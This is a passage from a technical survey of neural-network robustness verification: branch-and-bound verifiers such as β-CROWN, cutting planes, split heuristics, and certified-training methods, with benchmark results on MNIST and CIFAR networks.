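| Both active | 0.5 | Discard as proved |

After five subproblems, none remains unproved, so the margin is positive for every permitted input. The verifier did not need to split on the second neuron when the first was inactive. Larger searches save most of their time this way, because proving a case near the top of the tree eliminates every subproblem below it.

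### Enforcing the splits without a linear-programming solver

A split makes one neuron linear and also limits the inputs the verifier has to consider. Plain CROWN uses only the first fact, which made no difference in the example but often does. Suppose the bound in some subproblem is $1 - x_1 - x_2/2$, and the split requires $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. The bound's minimum over the whole box is −0.5, at (1, 1). But that point violates the split condition, and the minimum over the inputs that satisfy it is 0.5.

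A linear-programming solver would take the condition into account directly. β-CROWN does so by adding $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ to the bound, for some number $\beta \ge 0$. For inputs on the correct side of the split, the added term is zero or negative, so the new function is still a valid lower bound for them. Its minimum over the whole box is

$$1 - |1 - \beta| - |0.5 - \beta|.$$

The bound is −0.5 with $\beta = 0$ and rises to 0.5 with $\beta = 0.5$, which proves the subproblem. For a split that requires $z \ge 0$, β-CROWN subtracts $\beta z$ instead. It gives each split neuron its own multiplier, adds the terms as it works backwards through the network, and raises the bound by gradient ascent on all the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values. As with the slopes, any values in the allowed range give a valid bound.

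*Beta-CROWN* proves that the best choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives exactly the linear-programming bound when the hidden neurons' bounds are held fixed. β-CROWN can get a tighter bound if it also optimises the hidden neurons' bounds, which a linear program treats as fixed.

The multipliers also make the method complete. Some combinations of splits contradict each other, as when one split requires $z \le 0$ and another requires $z - 1 \ge 0$. Plain CROWN can't detect this and may return a negative bound for a subproblem that contains no inputs. β-CROWN adds the terms $\beta z$ and $-\beta(z - 1)$, which sum to $\beta$, so the bound rises without limit as $\beta$ grows and the verifier can discard the subproblem.

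β-CROWN was much faster than an earlier linear-programming verifier that chose its splits by the same rule. *Beta-CROWN* compares the two on 100 queries about a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. The earlier verifier averaged 2,368 seconds and 1,021 branches per query, or about 2.3 seconds per branch, and timed out on 36% of queries. β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and about 510,000 branches, or less than half a millisecond per branch, and timed out on 6%. At the earlier verifier's speed, that many branches would have taken almost two weeks. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since the earlier verifier ran on CPUs and β-CROWN on a GPU.

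### Cutting planes

The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately, so it can allow combinations of outputs that no real input produces. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes some of these combinations. Cuts often use an indicator $\delta$ for each unstable neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The exact ReLU then satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

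Letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1 gives back the triangle relaxation. A cut can link the indicators of several neurons.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends β-CROWN's multipliers from split conditions to arbitrary linear inequalities. It gets these inequalities, called cuts, from a mixed-integer programming solver, a general tool for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The cuts improved results on several benchmarks, but the solver may not produce any for a large network before time runs out.

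BICCOS gets its cuts from the search itself. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, noticed that an ordinary search makes no further use of a subproblem once it has proved it. If the proved subproblem had the neurons in a set $P$ active and those in a set $N$ inactive, BICCOS adds the cut

$$\sum_{i \in P} \delta_i - \sum_{i \in N} \delta_i \;\le\; |P| - 1,$$

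where $|P|$ is the number of neurons in $P$. Only the combination already proved breaks this inequality.

Suppose a verifier has proved the case in the two-neuron example where both neurons are active. The resulting cut is $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 1$. Each output satisfies $h_i \le 2\delta_i$, so their sum is at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5 in every remaining case. A new search that started with this cut would finish at its first bound, without splitting.

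Unlike traditional cuts, which remove only points that don't correspond to any real input, a BICCOS cut also removes real inputs already proved safe. The resulting bound therefore covers only the inputs not yet proved safe, and the true minimum over the whole permitted set could be lower. The robustness proof is still valid because the removed inputs already have a positive margin.

A cut involving many neurons removes very little, so BICCOS tries to shorten it. If a subproblem splits twelve neurons and the proof still works with only three of them, the shorter cut excludes 512 times as many combinations. BICCOS also builds many shallow search trees before the main search to collect useful cuts early. Zhou, Brix and colleagues report that BICCOS works on large CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, for which GCP-CROWN's solver could not supply cuts.

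### Clipping the input box

Tighter bounds on hidden neurons would improve every later bound, but recomputing them for each subproblem takes a lot of computation because a network usually has far more hidden neurons than outputs. Most implementations therefore compute them only once, before the first split. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to improve them during the search with little computation.

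Their method uses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. In the two-neuron example, the first bound was $m(x) \ge 0.5 - x_1$. Any counterexample must have a margin of zero or less, so it must have $x_1 \ge 0.5$. The verifier can shrink the range of $x_1$ from [−1, 1] to [0.5, 1]. Both neurons' inputs then lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes $0.8z + 0.4$, and

$$m(x) \;\ge\; 2.5 - 0.8 \cdot 2x_1 - 0.8 \;=\; 1.7 - 1.6x_1 \;\ge\; 0.1.$$

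That proves the whole example without a split.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. For a condition $a \cdot x + c \le 0$ on a box with centre $\hat{x}$ and half-widths $r$, the new upper limit on an input with $a_i > 0$ is

$$x_i \;\le\; \frac{-c - \sum_{j \ne i} \big(a_j \hat{x}_j - |a_j|\, r_j\big)}{a_i},$$

unless the old limit was already lower. If $a_i < 0$, the same expression gives a lower limit. The calculation is quick because the verifier only has to re-evaluate the hidden neurons' linear bounds on the smaller box. The paper gives the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem and re-evaluating them takes 0.3 seconds.

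Relaxed clipping doesn't help when a condition leaves the box unchanged. Under $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, for instance, each input can still reach both ends of its range. Complete clipping, the second algorithm, takes more computation but applies the condition directly to each neuron's bound. Under the same condition, it would lower the maximum of $x_1 + x_2/2$ from 1.5 to 0.5. Like β-CROWN, it uses one multiplier per condition, but it finds the best value of each multiplier exactly by sorting the points where the bound changes slope. With several conditions, it optimises the multipliers one at a time.

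In the same search, each round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, while a commercial linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and was only slightly more accurate. In the best case across benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%.

### Choosing where to split

The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the search tree. A good split raises the lower bound in both subproblems, but after a poor one, both are almost as hard as the original problem.

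Some verifiers split the inputs rather than the neurons. In the two-neuron example, a verifier could divide the range of $x_1$ at 0 and then divide the upper half at 0.5, also giving five subproblems in total. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. Bunel and colleagues tested it on the ACAS networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Their best method solved 98.4% of 188 queries within an hour each, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and changing one pixel usually has little effect on the margin, so verifiers for images mostly split neurons.

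Bunel and colleagues also proposed BaBSR, a rule that estimates how much a split on each unstable neuron would raise the lower bound. It scores every neuron in a single backward pass. The estimates are rough, so a later rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), tries a split on each of the neurons with the best BaBSR scores and compares the resulting bounds. In the *Beta-CROWN* tests on the small CIFAR-10 network, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds. On a deeper network, it reduced the branches from 205 to 41 but saved less than half a second, because most of the queries were already easy.

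FSB looks only one split ahead. Davis and colleagues tested a rule that also tries a second split after each candidate. Doing this throughout the search would cost too much, so in α,β-CROWN they used it only for the first five rounds, with 15 candidate neurons, and then switched to FSB. A poor choice near the top of the tree does the most damage, since the verifier may have to repeat the same work in every branch below it. Their scores also reward balance. In one version, if a split settles the state of $a$ other neurons in one branch and $b$ in the other, its score is

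$$\frac{ab}{a + b + 1}.$$

A split that settles five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while a split that settles nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8.

On six image networks, this lookahead made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on average for proofs that needed branch and bound. α,β-CROWN completed 413 such proofs with the lookahead and 411 with FSB within the time limits. Three of the six networks had adversarial training, so the test does not show how much networks with standard training would benefit.

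The gains were larger but less consistent in Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors. On one benchmark of 235 queries, Marabou solved 47 with lookahead, up 57% from 30. On some MNIST networks, it solved slightly fewer queries with lookahead than with the rule lookahead replaced. Lookahead also adds a fixed amount of work at the start. The time for one easy query rose from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while the time for a hard one fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

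### Tighter upper bounds

All the techniques above raise the lower bound. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, tried to improve the upper bound as well, using an optimiser in place of the usual PGD attack. They write each unstable neuron's input as $z = p - q$ and its output as $p$, with

$$p \ge 0, \qquad q \ge 0, \qquad pq = 0.$$

At least one of $p$ and $q$ must be zero, so $p$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ exactly. A nonlinear solver then searches for the lowest margin. It may stop at a local minimum, but its answer corresponds to a real input (up to a very small numerical tolerance), so the margin there is an upper bound on the lowest margin.

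For 100 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.03, E-Globe's upper bounds were on average 0.003 above the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for PGD. At a radius of 0.01, the gaps were 0.0005 and 0.17. Li, Kazi and colleagues report that PGD produced a bound for only 42 of the 100 images at the larger radius and 21 at the smaller one, while E-Globe always produced one. That comparison is unfair to PGD because they counted it as failing whenever it found no counterexample, even though the margin at any input it tries is an upper bound. PGD was far faster, taking about 0.002 seconds per image, while the solver could take up to 30 seconds.

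A better upper bound can reveal a counterexample that PGD missed, which ends the search. But an upper bound can't prove an image robust, however close it is to the true minimum, so E-Globe runs β-CROWN alongside the solver. It uses the solver's result to choose splits, giving a bonus to those that match the pattern of active and inactive neurons at the lowest margin found so far. This raised the lower bound faster than FSB alone, but the test covered only one image. Reusing the previous solution after each split made the solver two to five times faster, also in a single test case. E-Globe can also stop when its upper and lower bounds are within a chosen tolerance, even if one is positive and the other negative, so its designers class it as an incomplete verifier.

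### The worst case

A network with $k$ unstable neurons has up to $2^k$ combinations of active and inactive states. A search that reached all of them would go through $2^{k+1} - 1$ subproblems, including the intermediate ones. In the example, $k = 2$, so the maximum is seven, but the search needed only five. Some combinations may contain no inputs, and a good bound can prove many others robust at once.

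When a search must check nearly every combination, faster hardware helps little. Each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, so a verifier that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time. Tighter bounds and better splits are more useful because they can remove whole branches of the tree.

Bunel and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017), the creators of Reluplex, with proving that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but there may be no comparably short way to show that none exists. If the complexity classes NP and coNP are different, which most computer scientists consider likely, some robust cases have no short proof in any proof system.

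These results are about the hardest cases among all possible networks and inputs, so they don't imply that a particular image on a particular network is hard, or that the time always grows like $2^k$. The ACAS networks have 300 hidden neurons and up to $2^{300}$ combinations, yet Bunel and colleagues solved nearly all the queries about them. NP-completeness doesn't explain why a verifier timed out on a given image, since the cause may be loose bounds, poor splits or too short a time limit.

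### When to use mixed-integer programming

A verifier can encode the whole problem using the ReLU formulas, with $\delta$ restricted to 0 or 1, and give it to a mixed-integer programming solver instead of running its own search. The solver runs a general-purpose branch and bound with its own relaxations and cuts. Tjeng and colleagues used this approach to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier.

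A mixed-integer solver works best when few neurons are unstable. Li and colleagues compared one with E-Globe on 100 CIFAR-10 cases. The solver could finish within milliseconds when few neurons were unstable, but above about 120 unstable neurons it was typically a hundred times slower than E-Globe's upper-bound calculation, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. The comparison is uneven because the solver was computing the exact minimum and E-Globe only an upper bound. But specialised complete verifiers also do better than mixed-integer solvers on larger problems. On the three CIFAR-10 networks in the *Beta-CROWN* tests, a mixed-integer verifier timed out on 68%, 46% and 40% of queries, compared with 3%, 2% and 0% for β-CROWN with FSB.

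Mixed-integer programming is still useful for parts of the problem. For some small fully connected MNIST networks, *Beta-CROWN* spends up to 80% of the time limit computing tighter bounds for hidden neurons with a mixed-integer solver before starting branch and bound. The paper reports that this is worthwhile because the tighter bounds make some unstable neurons stable and shrink the triangles of the rest.

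## Why ordinary training makes proofs hard

Branch and bound is fast when few neurons are unstable and the bound is close to the true margin before the first split. Networks with standard training usually meet neither condition. The width of a computed bound depends on the sizes of the individual weights, but standard training only controls their combined effect.

### Interval widths grow with depth

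Interval arithmetic shows the effect most simply. Let $\rho_{k-1}$ be the list of half-widths of the intervals for the outputs of layer $k-1$, with $\rho_0 = \epsilon$ for every pixel. The half-widths of the inputs to the neurons in layer $k$ are then

$$r_k = |W_k|\,\rho_{k-1},$$

where $|W_k|$ is the layer's weight matrix with every minus sign removed. A ReLU can narrow an interval but never widen it, so $\rho_k \le r_k$, and

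$$r_k \;\le\; |W_k|\,|W_{k-1}| \cdots |W_1|\,\rho_0.$$

In the real network, a pixel affects a later neuron along many paths, and the positive and negative effects partly cancel. This formula adds up the sizes of the effects, so none of them cancel.

The growth can be very fast. An invented example is a network with 100 inputs and 100 neurons in each layer, where every weight is 0.14 in size and has a random sign. This is a normal scale for an untrained ReLU network because it keeps the typical neuron input about the same size in every layer, here about 1. Each layer multiplies the half-widths by $100 \times 0.14 = 14$, and the ReLUs then halve them on average. The results below are for a radius of 2/255 and assume that neuron inputs follow a bell curve.

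| Layer | Half-width of neuron inputs | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 56% |
| 3 | 5.4 | nearly all |

By the third layer, the intervals are several times wider than the values they contain, so almost every interval includes zero.

Wide intervals also make the relaxation looser. When a neuron's interval is centred on zero, the triangle's largest gap from the true ReLU is a quarter of the interval's width. In the invented network, that gap would be about 0.05 in the first layer and 2.7 in the third. CROWN would compute narrower intervals, but looseness in early layers would still carry over to later layers. If hundreds of neurons each loosen the final bound, the verifier may need many levels of splits before the bound turns positive.

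### What the training loss leaves free

Standard training adjusts the weights according to the network's outputs on unmodified images, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose two hidden neurons have the same input $z$, which ranges from −1 to 1, and their weights into a neuron in the next layer are 100 and −100. Their contributions cancel exactly on every image, so the network's outputs and training loss are the same as if both weights were zero. But interval arithmetic allows the pair to contribute anything from −100 to 100, and even the triangle relaxation allows contributions as low as −50. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, would gradually shrink this pair, but it isn't designed to keep intervals narrow.

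Adversarial training leaves the same freedom. Its loss depends on the outputs for perturbed images, and the two neurons cancel on those as well. It does help in one simple case, which Xiao and colleagues work out. For a network with a single linear layer, the worst perturbation lowers a score $w \cdot x + b$ by exactly

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Training against that perturbation therefore penalises the sum of absolute weights, an L1 penalty that tends to drive many weights to zero. The same sum gives the interval's half-width, so the bound is exact here. In a deeper network, adversarial training limits how far perturbations move the final scores, but the interval widths depend on the absolute weights of each layer separately.

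Xiao and colleagues observed that adversarially trained deep networks also often had many near-empty weight matrices, which should make them easier to verify than standard-trained ones. Even so, their adversarially trained MNIST network, described earlier, yielded only 19 proofs on 100 images.

### Unstable neurons in a standard-trained network

Lyu and colleagues (2021) counted neuron states in a large convolutional network after standard training on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data (*Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*). They computed interval bounds at a radius of 2/255 and averaged the results over 100 test images. Most neurons were unstable, and in the later layers practically all of them were, much as in the invented network above.

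Because the intervals are loose, this count overstates how many neurons switch. On MNIST networks, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by 128.5%, compared with the tighter bounds of an exact verifier. An improved version, which cancels shared terms for neurons known to be always active, was off by less than 36.8% in that layer and by less than 0.4% in the first two. The real share of unstable neurons in the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network could therefore be well below 100%.

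Lyu and colleagues also compared intervals with linear bound propagation on a standard-trained network of the same design. They used a variant of CROWN that needs less computation and substitutes backwards through only one layer at a time. Across a broad range of radii, its ranges for the output scores were one to three orders of magnitude narrower than those from interval arithmetic, which shows how much of the interval width on a standard-trained network comes from lost cancellation. Full CROWN needed more than the 12 gigabytes of memory on their GPU and took about half an hour per image on a CPU, but better implementations and larger GPUs have since made it practical on such networks.

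### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues tested whether linear bounds, already much better than intervals, could be improved enough to settle most images without splitting. They showed that many fast verifiers, including CROWN, approximate the same problem, in which each neuron has a separate convex relaxation. For ReLU networks, the best relaxation of this kind is the triangle. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to solve that problem exactly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with standard, adversarial and certified training.

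Solving the relaxation exactly did not significantly narrow the gap between what the fast verifiers could prove and what PGD attacks could refute. Most of the looseness therefore came from relaxing neurons separately, which a better solver for the same relaxation could not fix. Weak attacks could also have caused part of the gap.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because splits and cutting planes get past the barrier. But both take time, and a network with looser relaxations needs more of them.

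### Relating timeouts to measured features

A timeout on an ordinary benchmark is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the image was robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* presents VeriStress-GT, a collection of methods for building networks and inputs whose robustness is proven by a separate mathematical argument. A verifier that times out on one of these cases has failed to prove a property that is known to hold.

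Four of the recipes bear directly on the mechanism above:

- **Contractive networks.** Every convolutional block shrinks the largest possible change to its inputs by a fixed factor between 0.70 and 0.98. The networks have up to ten blocks, so a change shrinks as it passes through them.
- **Paired biases.** The correct class's score includes many differences of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s + c)$ with $b > c$. These can never be negative, but a relaxation that treats the two ReLUs separately allows negative values, as with the cancelling pair.
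- **Exclusive patterns.** Neurons come in pairs with opposite inputs, arranged so that at least one of each pair is always active. Each neuron is unstable, and the proof depends on knowing that both can't be inactive at once.
- **Exact radius.** A mixed-integer solver finds the critical radius of a small network with two hidden layers, and the test uses a radius between 50% and 99.999% of it.

The verifiers had 600 seconds per case on a server with 32 processor cores. NeuralSAT, one of the four in this table, uses search methods from logic solvers. PyRAT is another recent verifier.

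| Recipe | Cases | α,β-CROWN proved | Marabou proved | NeuralSAT proved | PyRAT proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive networks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Exclusive patterns | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 |

None of these verifiers failed because of depth alone. The contractive networks were among the deepest in the test, and the recipe placed neurons near the point where they switch, but the factor that limits real changes in such a network also limits the interval widths. A small network can be hard to verify if the radius is close enough to the critical one. The exact-radius cases had only 50 inputs and at most 100 neurons per hidden layer, and α,β-CROWN timed out on 12 of the 31.

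VeriStress-GT also measures five features of each case, without using any particular verifier. They are the smallest margin among sampled inputs, the looseness of the interval bound, the share of unstable neurons, the number of different local slopes among the samples, and the number of inputs that noticeably affect the margin. If $\hat{m}$ is the smallest sampled margin and $L$ is the lower bound from interval arithmetic, the looseness is

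$$G = \frac{\hat{m} - L}{|\hat{m}| + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, with a true minimum of 0.5 and an interval bound of −1.5, $G$ would be 4 if sampling found the minimum. The number of inputs that matter is the average over samples of

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i |g_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2},$$

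where $g$ is the gradient of the margin. It equals 1 if a single input matters and 50 if fifty inputs matter equally.

Constructed cases allow one feature to be varied while others stay nearly constant. In one further recipe, all sampled inputs had the same local slope and $d_{\text{eff}}$ was about zero, so the network was almost as simple as possible near the image. Verifiers still slowed down or timed out as $G$ grew. Across all cases, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when $d_{\text{eff}}$ was small, so a count of unstable neurons is an incomplete guide to difficulty.

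The test also included two older competition benchmarks with ordinarily trained networks. Of the 90 MNIST queries, the last 16 had a $G$ of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the others. Of the 30 queries about convolutional networks, seven had a $d_{\text{eff}}$ above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove any one of them. The paper attributes the difficulty to loose intervals in the MNIST group and to widely spread sensitivity in the convolutional group.

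These explanations are plausible but less secure than those for the constructed cases. $G$ becomes very large when the sampled margin is close to zero, so a high value may reflect a nearly fragile image. Part of the contrast between the benchmarks comes from image size, because an MNIST image has only 784 inputs and its $d_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed that. The benchmarks also weren't designed to compare training methods, so they can't show how much of the difficulty standard training causes.

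### Penalties and pruning

Since the interval formula depends on absolute weights, the simplest remedy is to penalise them. Xiao and colleagues added several measures one after another to the adversarial training of a small MNIST network, at a radius of 0.1:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
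| With an L1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| With small weights removed | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| With rarely switching ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| With a stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The top row comes from 100 images with an hour allowed for each, and the other rows come from 10,000 images with two minutes allowed for each. The L1 penalty produced most of the speed-up and lowered clean accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. Part of the speed-up came from the mixed-integer verifier that Xiao and colleagues used, which has fewer variables to handle when many weights are zero. A verifier based on bound propagation might therefore speed up less.

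Small-weight pruning sets every weight below 0.001 in size to zero. ReLU pruning replaces a neuron's output with zero if the neuron is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and makes the neuron linear if it is inactive on fewer than 10%. The verifier then never has to split on that neuron.

The stability loss goes further and penalises unstable neurons during training. For a neuron with interval bounds $l$ and $u$, the penalty is

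$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u).$$

If both bounds have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If they have opposite signs and are large in magnitude, the penalty is close to 1. For example, a neuron with bounds of −2 and 2 has a penalty of about 0.995. Unlike a count of unstable neurons, this function has a gradient that training can use. Interval arithmetic flags every unstable neuron, so the loss penalises all of them.

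With a larger weight on this loss, an MNIST network had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without it, and the verifier ran 65 times faster. Clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, the stability loss lowered clean accuracy from 64.64% to 61.12% and raised verified accuracy only from 45.53% to 45.93%. At 8/255, verified accuracy nearly tripled, as described earlier, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than an MNIST one.

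These measures can also be added to standard training, and Xiao and colleagues expect them to speed up exact verification with any training procedure, but every network in their tables had adversarial training. A standard-trained network with few unstable neurons could still have adversarial examples for most images, in which case the verifier would finish sooner but prove few images robust.

IBP-R, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), falls between these measures and full certified training. It runs attacks over a region larger than the permitted set and adds a penalty, based on interval bounds, that reduces the gap between the network and its relaxation. They intended branch and bound to complete the verification, and reported good results for small radii on CIFAR-10.

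### Certified training with interval bounds

In the basic method of certified training, interval bound propagation (IBP), the network's loss is a mixture,

$$\kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{ver}},$$

where $L_{\text{ver}}$ is the loss computed from the lowest margins that interval arithmetic allows. Every wide interval now raises the loss, including intervals that are wide only because the formula ignores cancellation. Training can no longer leave a cancelling pair in place at no cost.

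The intervals in an untrained network are so wide that this loss is useless at first. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the standard remedies are to start from unusually small random weights, train on clean images for a while, and then raise the radius gradually from zero.

Networks trained this way become easy to bound largely because many of their neurons become inactive and output only zero. Lyu and colleagues found that most neurons in an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network were always inactive. Interval arithmetic is exact for such neurons, and linear bounds on this network were hardly tighter than interval bounds. To test this explanation, they kept the weights unchanged but replaced each ReLU with a "leaky" one, which outputs a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero. The linear bounds then became much tighter than the interval bounds, even when the fraction was only 0.01.

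Inactive neurons may contribute to lower clean accuracy. Lyu and colleagues designed an activation that also levels off at a learned upper value, so a neuron can be stable without outputting zero. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, one version raised the verified accuracy of a large IBP-trained network from 85.2% to 89.1%, and its clean accuracy from 97.3% to 97.8%.

More recent methods use the interval loss less strictly. MTL-IBP mixes it with the loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ on an adversarial example:

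$$\alpha\, L_{\text{ver}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{adv}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is adversarial training, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is pure interval training. SABR covers a similar range by computing intervals over a smaller box, centred on a point chosen by PGD and $\tau$ times as wide as the permitted set, for some $\tau$ below 1. The resulting loss is not a true upper bound on the worst case, but verification is still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole permitted set.

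These methods produce networks that are harder to bound than IBP-trained ones, so they rely on branch and bound to prove more images robust. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and ran CROWN once on each image, without splitting. For the IBP network, CROWN proved 53.21% of the images robust and the accuracy under attack was 57.50%, so few images remained unresolved. For the MTL-IBP network, the figures were 50.09% and 68.76%. In the original MTL-IBP results, branch and bound narrowed such a gap by raising verified accuracy from 51.35% with CROWN alone to 63.24% with a complete verifier.

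Even so, most proofs finish quickly. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the best trade-offs between clean and verified accuracy stayed the same. Total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

Training for one kind of bound may not help much with another. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2018 result in which two certification methods each worked significantly less well on networks trained for the other. Certified training produces both robustness and a good fit to a particular way of computing bounds.

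### The price in clean accuracy

Every method above has settings that trade clean accuracy for verified accuracy, so comparing one network from each method can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if no other network found for the same task is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each method and task, they ran an automated search three times, trying 100 training configurations each time, and then verified selected networks with α,β-CROWN. All networks in this table have the same seven-layer design. CROWN-IBP is a variant of IBP that uses CROWN for the final bound.

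| Method | CIFAR-10 at 2/255: clean / verified | CIFAR-10 at 8/255: clean / verified | Tiny ImageNet at 1/255: clean / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40% / 55.54% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.78% / 59.86% | 55.11% / 33.77% | 32.38% / 20.71% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| SABR | 81.96% / 64.11% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 42.10% / 27.42% |

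These are single points chosen from each front. At the two smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than the older methods on both measures. SABR tends to keep more clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP reaches the highest verified accuracy. At 8/255, verified accuracy is close to 35% for every method, and IBP, the oldest of the four, is still competitive. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

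The study has no standard-trained network for comparison, so it doesn't show the full loss in clean accuracy from training for verification. The standard-trained WideResNet on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10, about 13 points above the best clean accuracy in the table at 2/255 and 39 points above the best at 8/255. But it is also a much larger network, which must account for some of the difference. On MNIST the loss is small even at a radius of 0.3, where one IBP network had a clean accuracy of 98.52% and a verified accuracy of 94.00%.

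The figures in the table are probably somewhat too high for new images, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test set, as is common in the field. They call this practice "clearly problematic" and repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a separate validation set. The resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Differences of less than half a point mean little, since retraining with other seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. The seven-layer network in the 2026 competition, with 83.54% clean and 66.04% verified accuracy at 2/255, beats every network in the table for that radius on both measures.

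## Verified accuracy reached without certified training

Certified training makes robustness easier to prove but lowers clean accuracy. On adversarially trained networks with up to about 60,000 neurons, verifiers have still proved robustness for most of the correct predictions that attacks could not change, at least at small perturbation radii. For standard-trained networks, most published verification rates are for small MNIST classifiers.

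### The first exact results

In the best-known early result, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial error of exactly 4.38% for an MNIST network at a radius of 0.1. That network came from certified training by Kolter and Wong. The paper's largest network, a residual CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, also had certified training. On average, only 1,906 of its ReLUs were unstable, so its size is a poor guide to what the verifier could do with other networks.

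Tjeng and colleagues got an exact result for one adversarially trained network, a fully connected MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. It misclassified 4.02% of the test images and had adversarial examples for another 5.72%. The verifier proved it robust on the remaining 90.26%. The best earlier method had proved it robust on only 84.59%, and it classified 90.97% correctly under the PGD attack, so the true value was much closer to the PGD figure. Checking all 10,000 images took about ten hours on eight processors.

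They also tested an adversarially trained convolutional network with the same architecture as the 4.38% network, which allows a direct comparison of the two training methods:

| MNIST, 4,804 ReLUs, radius 0.1 | Certified training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.11% | 99.04% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 95.89% | 95.90% |
| Verified accuracy | 95.62% | 92.79% |
| Unresolved share | 0% | 3.00% |
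| Average number of unstable ReLUs | 121 | 546 |
| Average time per image | 3.5 s | 136 s |

The two networks did equally well against PGD. The adversarially trained one had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs, and verifying its images took 39 times as long on average. Its robust accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%, so it could be slightly more robust than the other network or almost three points less robust. The time also varied widely between images. At least half needed no branching, while the hardest 1% each needed more than 20,000 search nodes.

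Tjeng and colleagues added an L1 penalty on the weights when they adversarially trained both of these networks. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues at the same radius, such a penalty raised verified accuracy from 19% to about 82%. The figures of 90.26% and 92.79% are therefore probably much higher than plain adversarial training would have given with the same verifier.

### Adversarially trained networks since 2021

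Two papers from 2021 supply most of the later figures. *PRIMA* (2021) presents an incomplete verifier that gets around the convex relaxation barrier by relaxing ReLUs in groups of three instead of one at a time. *Beta-CROWN* compares its branch-and-bound verifier with PRIMA on many of the same networks. Some of these networks came from Dathathri and colleagues, who in 2020 tried to certify "verification-agnostic" networks, which are trained without regard to verification.

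The table gives the highest verified accuracy that Tjeng and colleagues or *Beta-CROWN* report for each network. The first two are the ones with an L1 penalty, from a paper first posted in 2017 and published in 2019.

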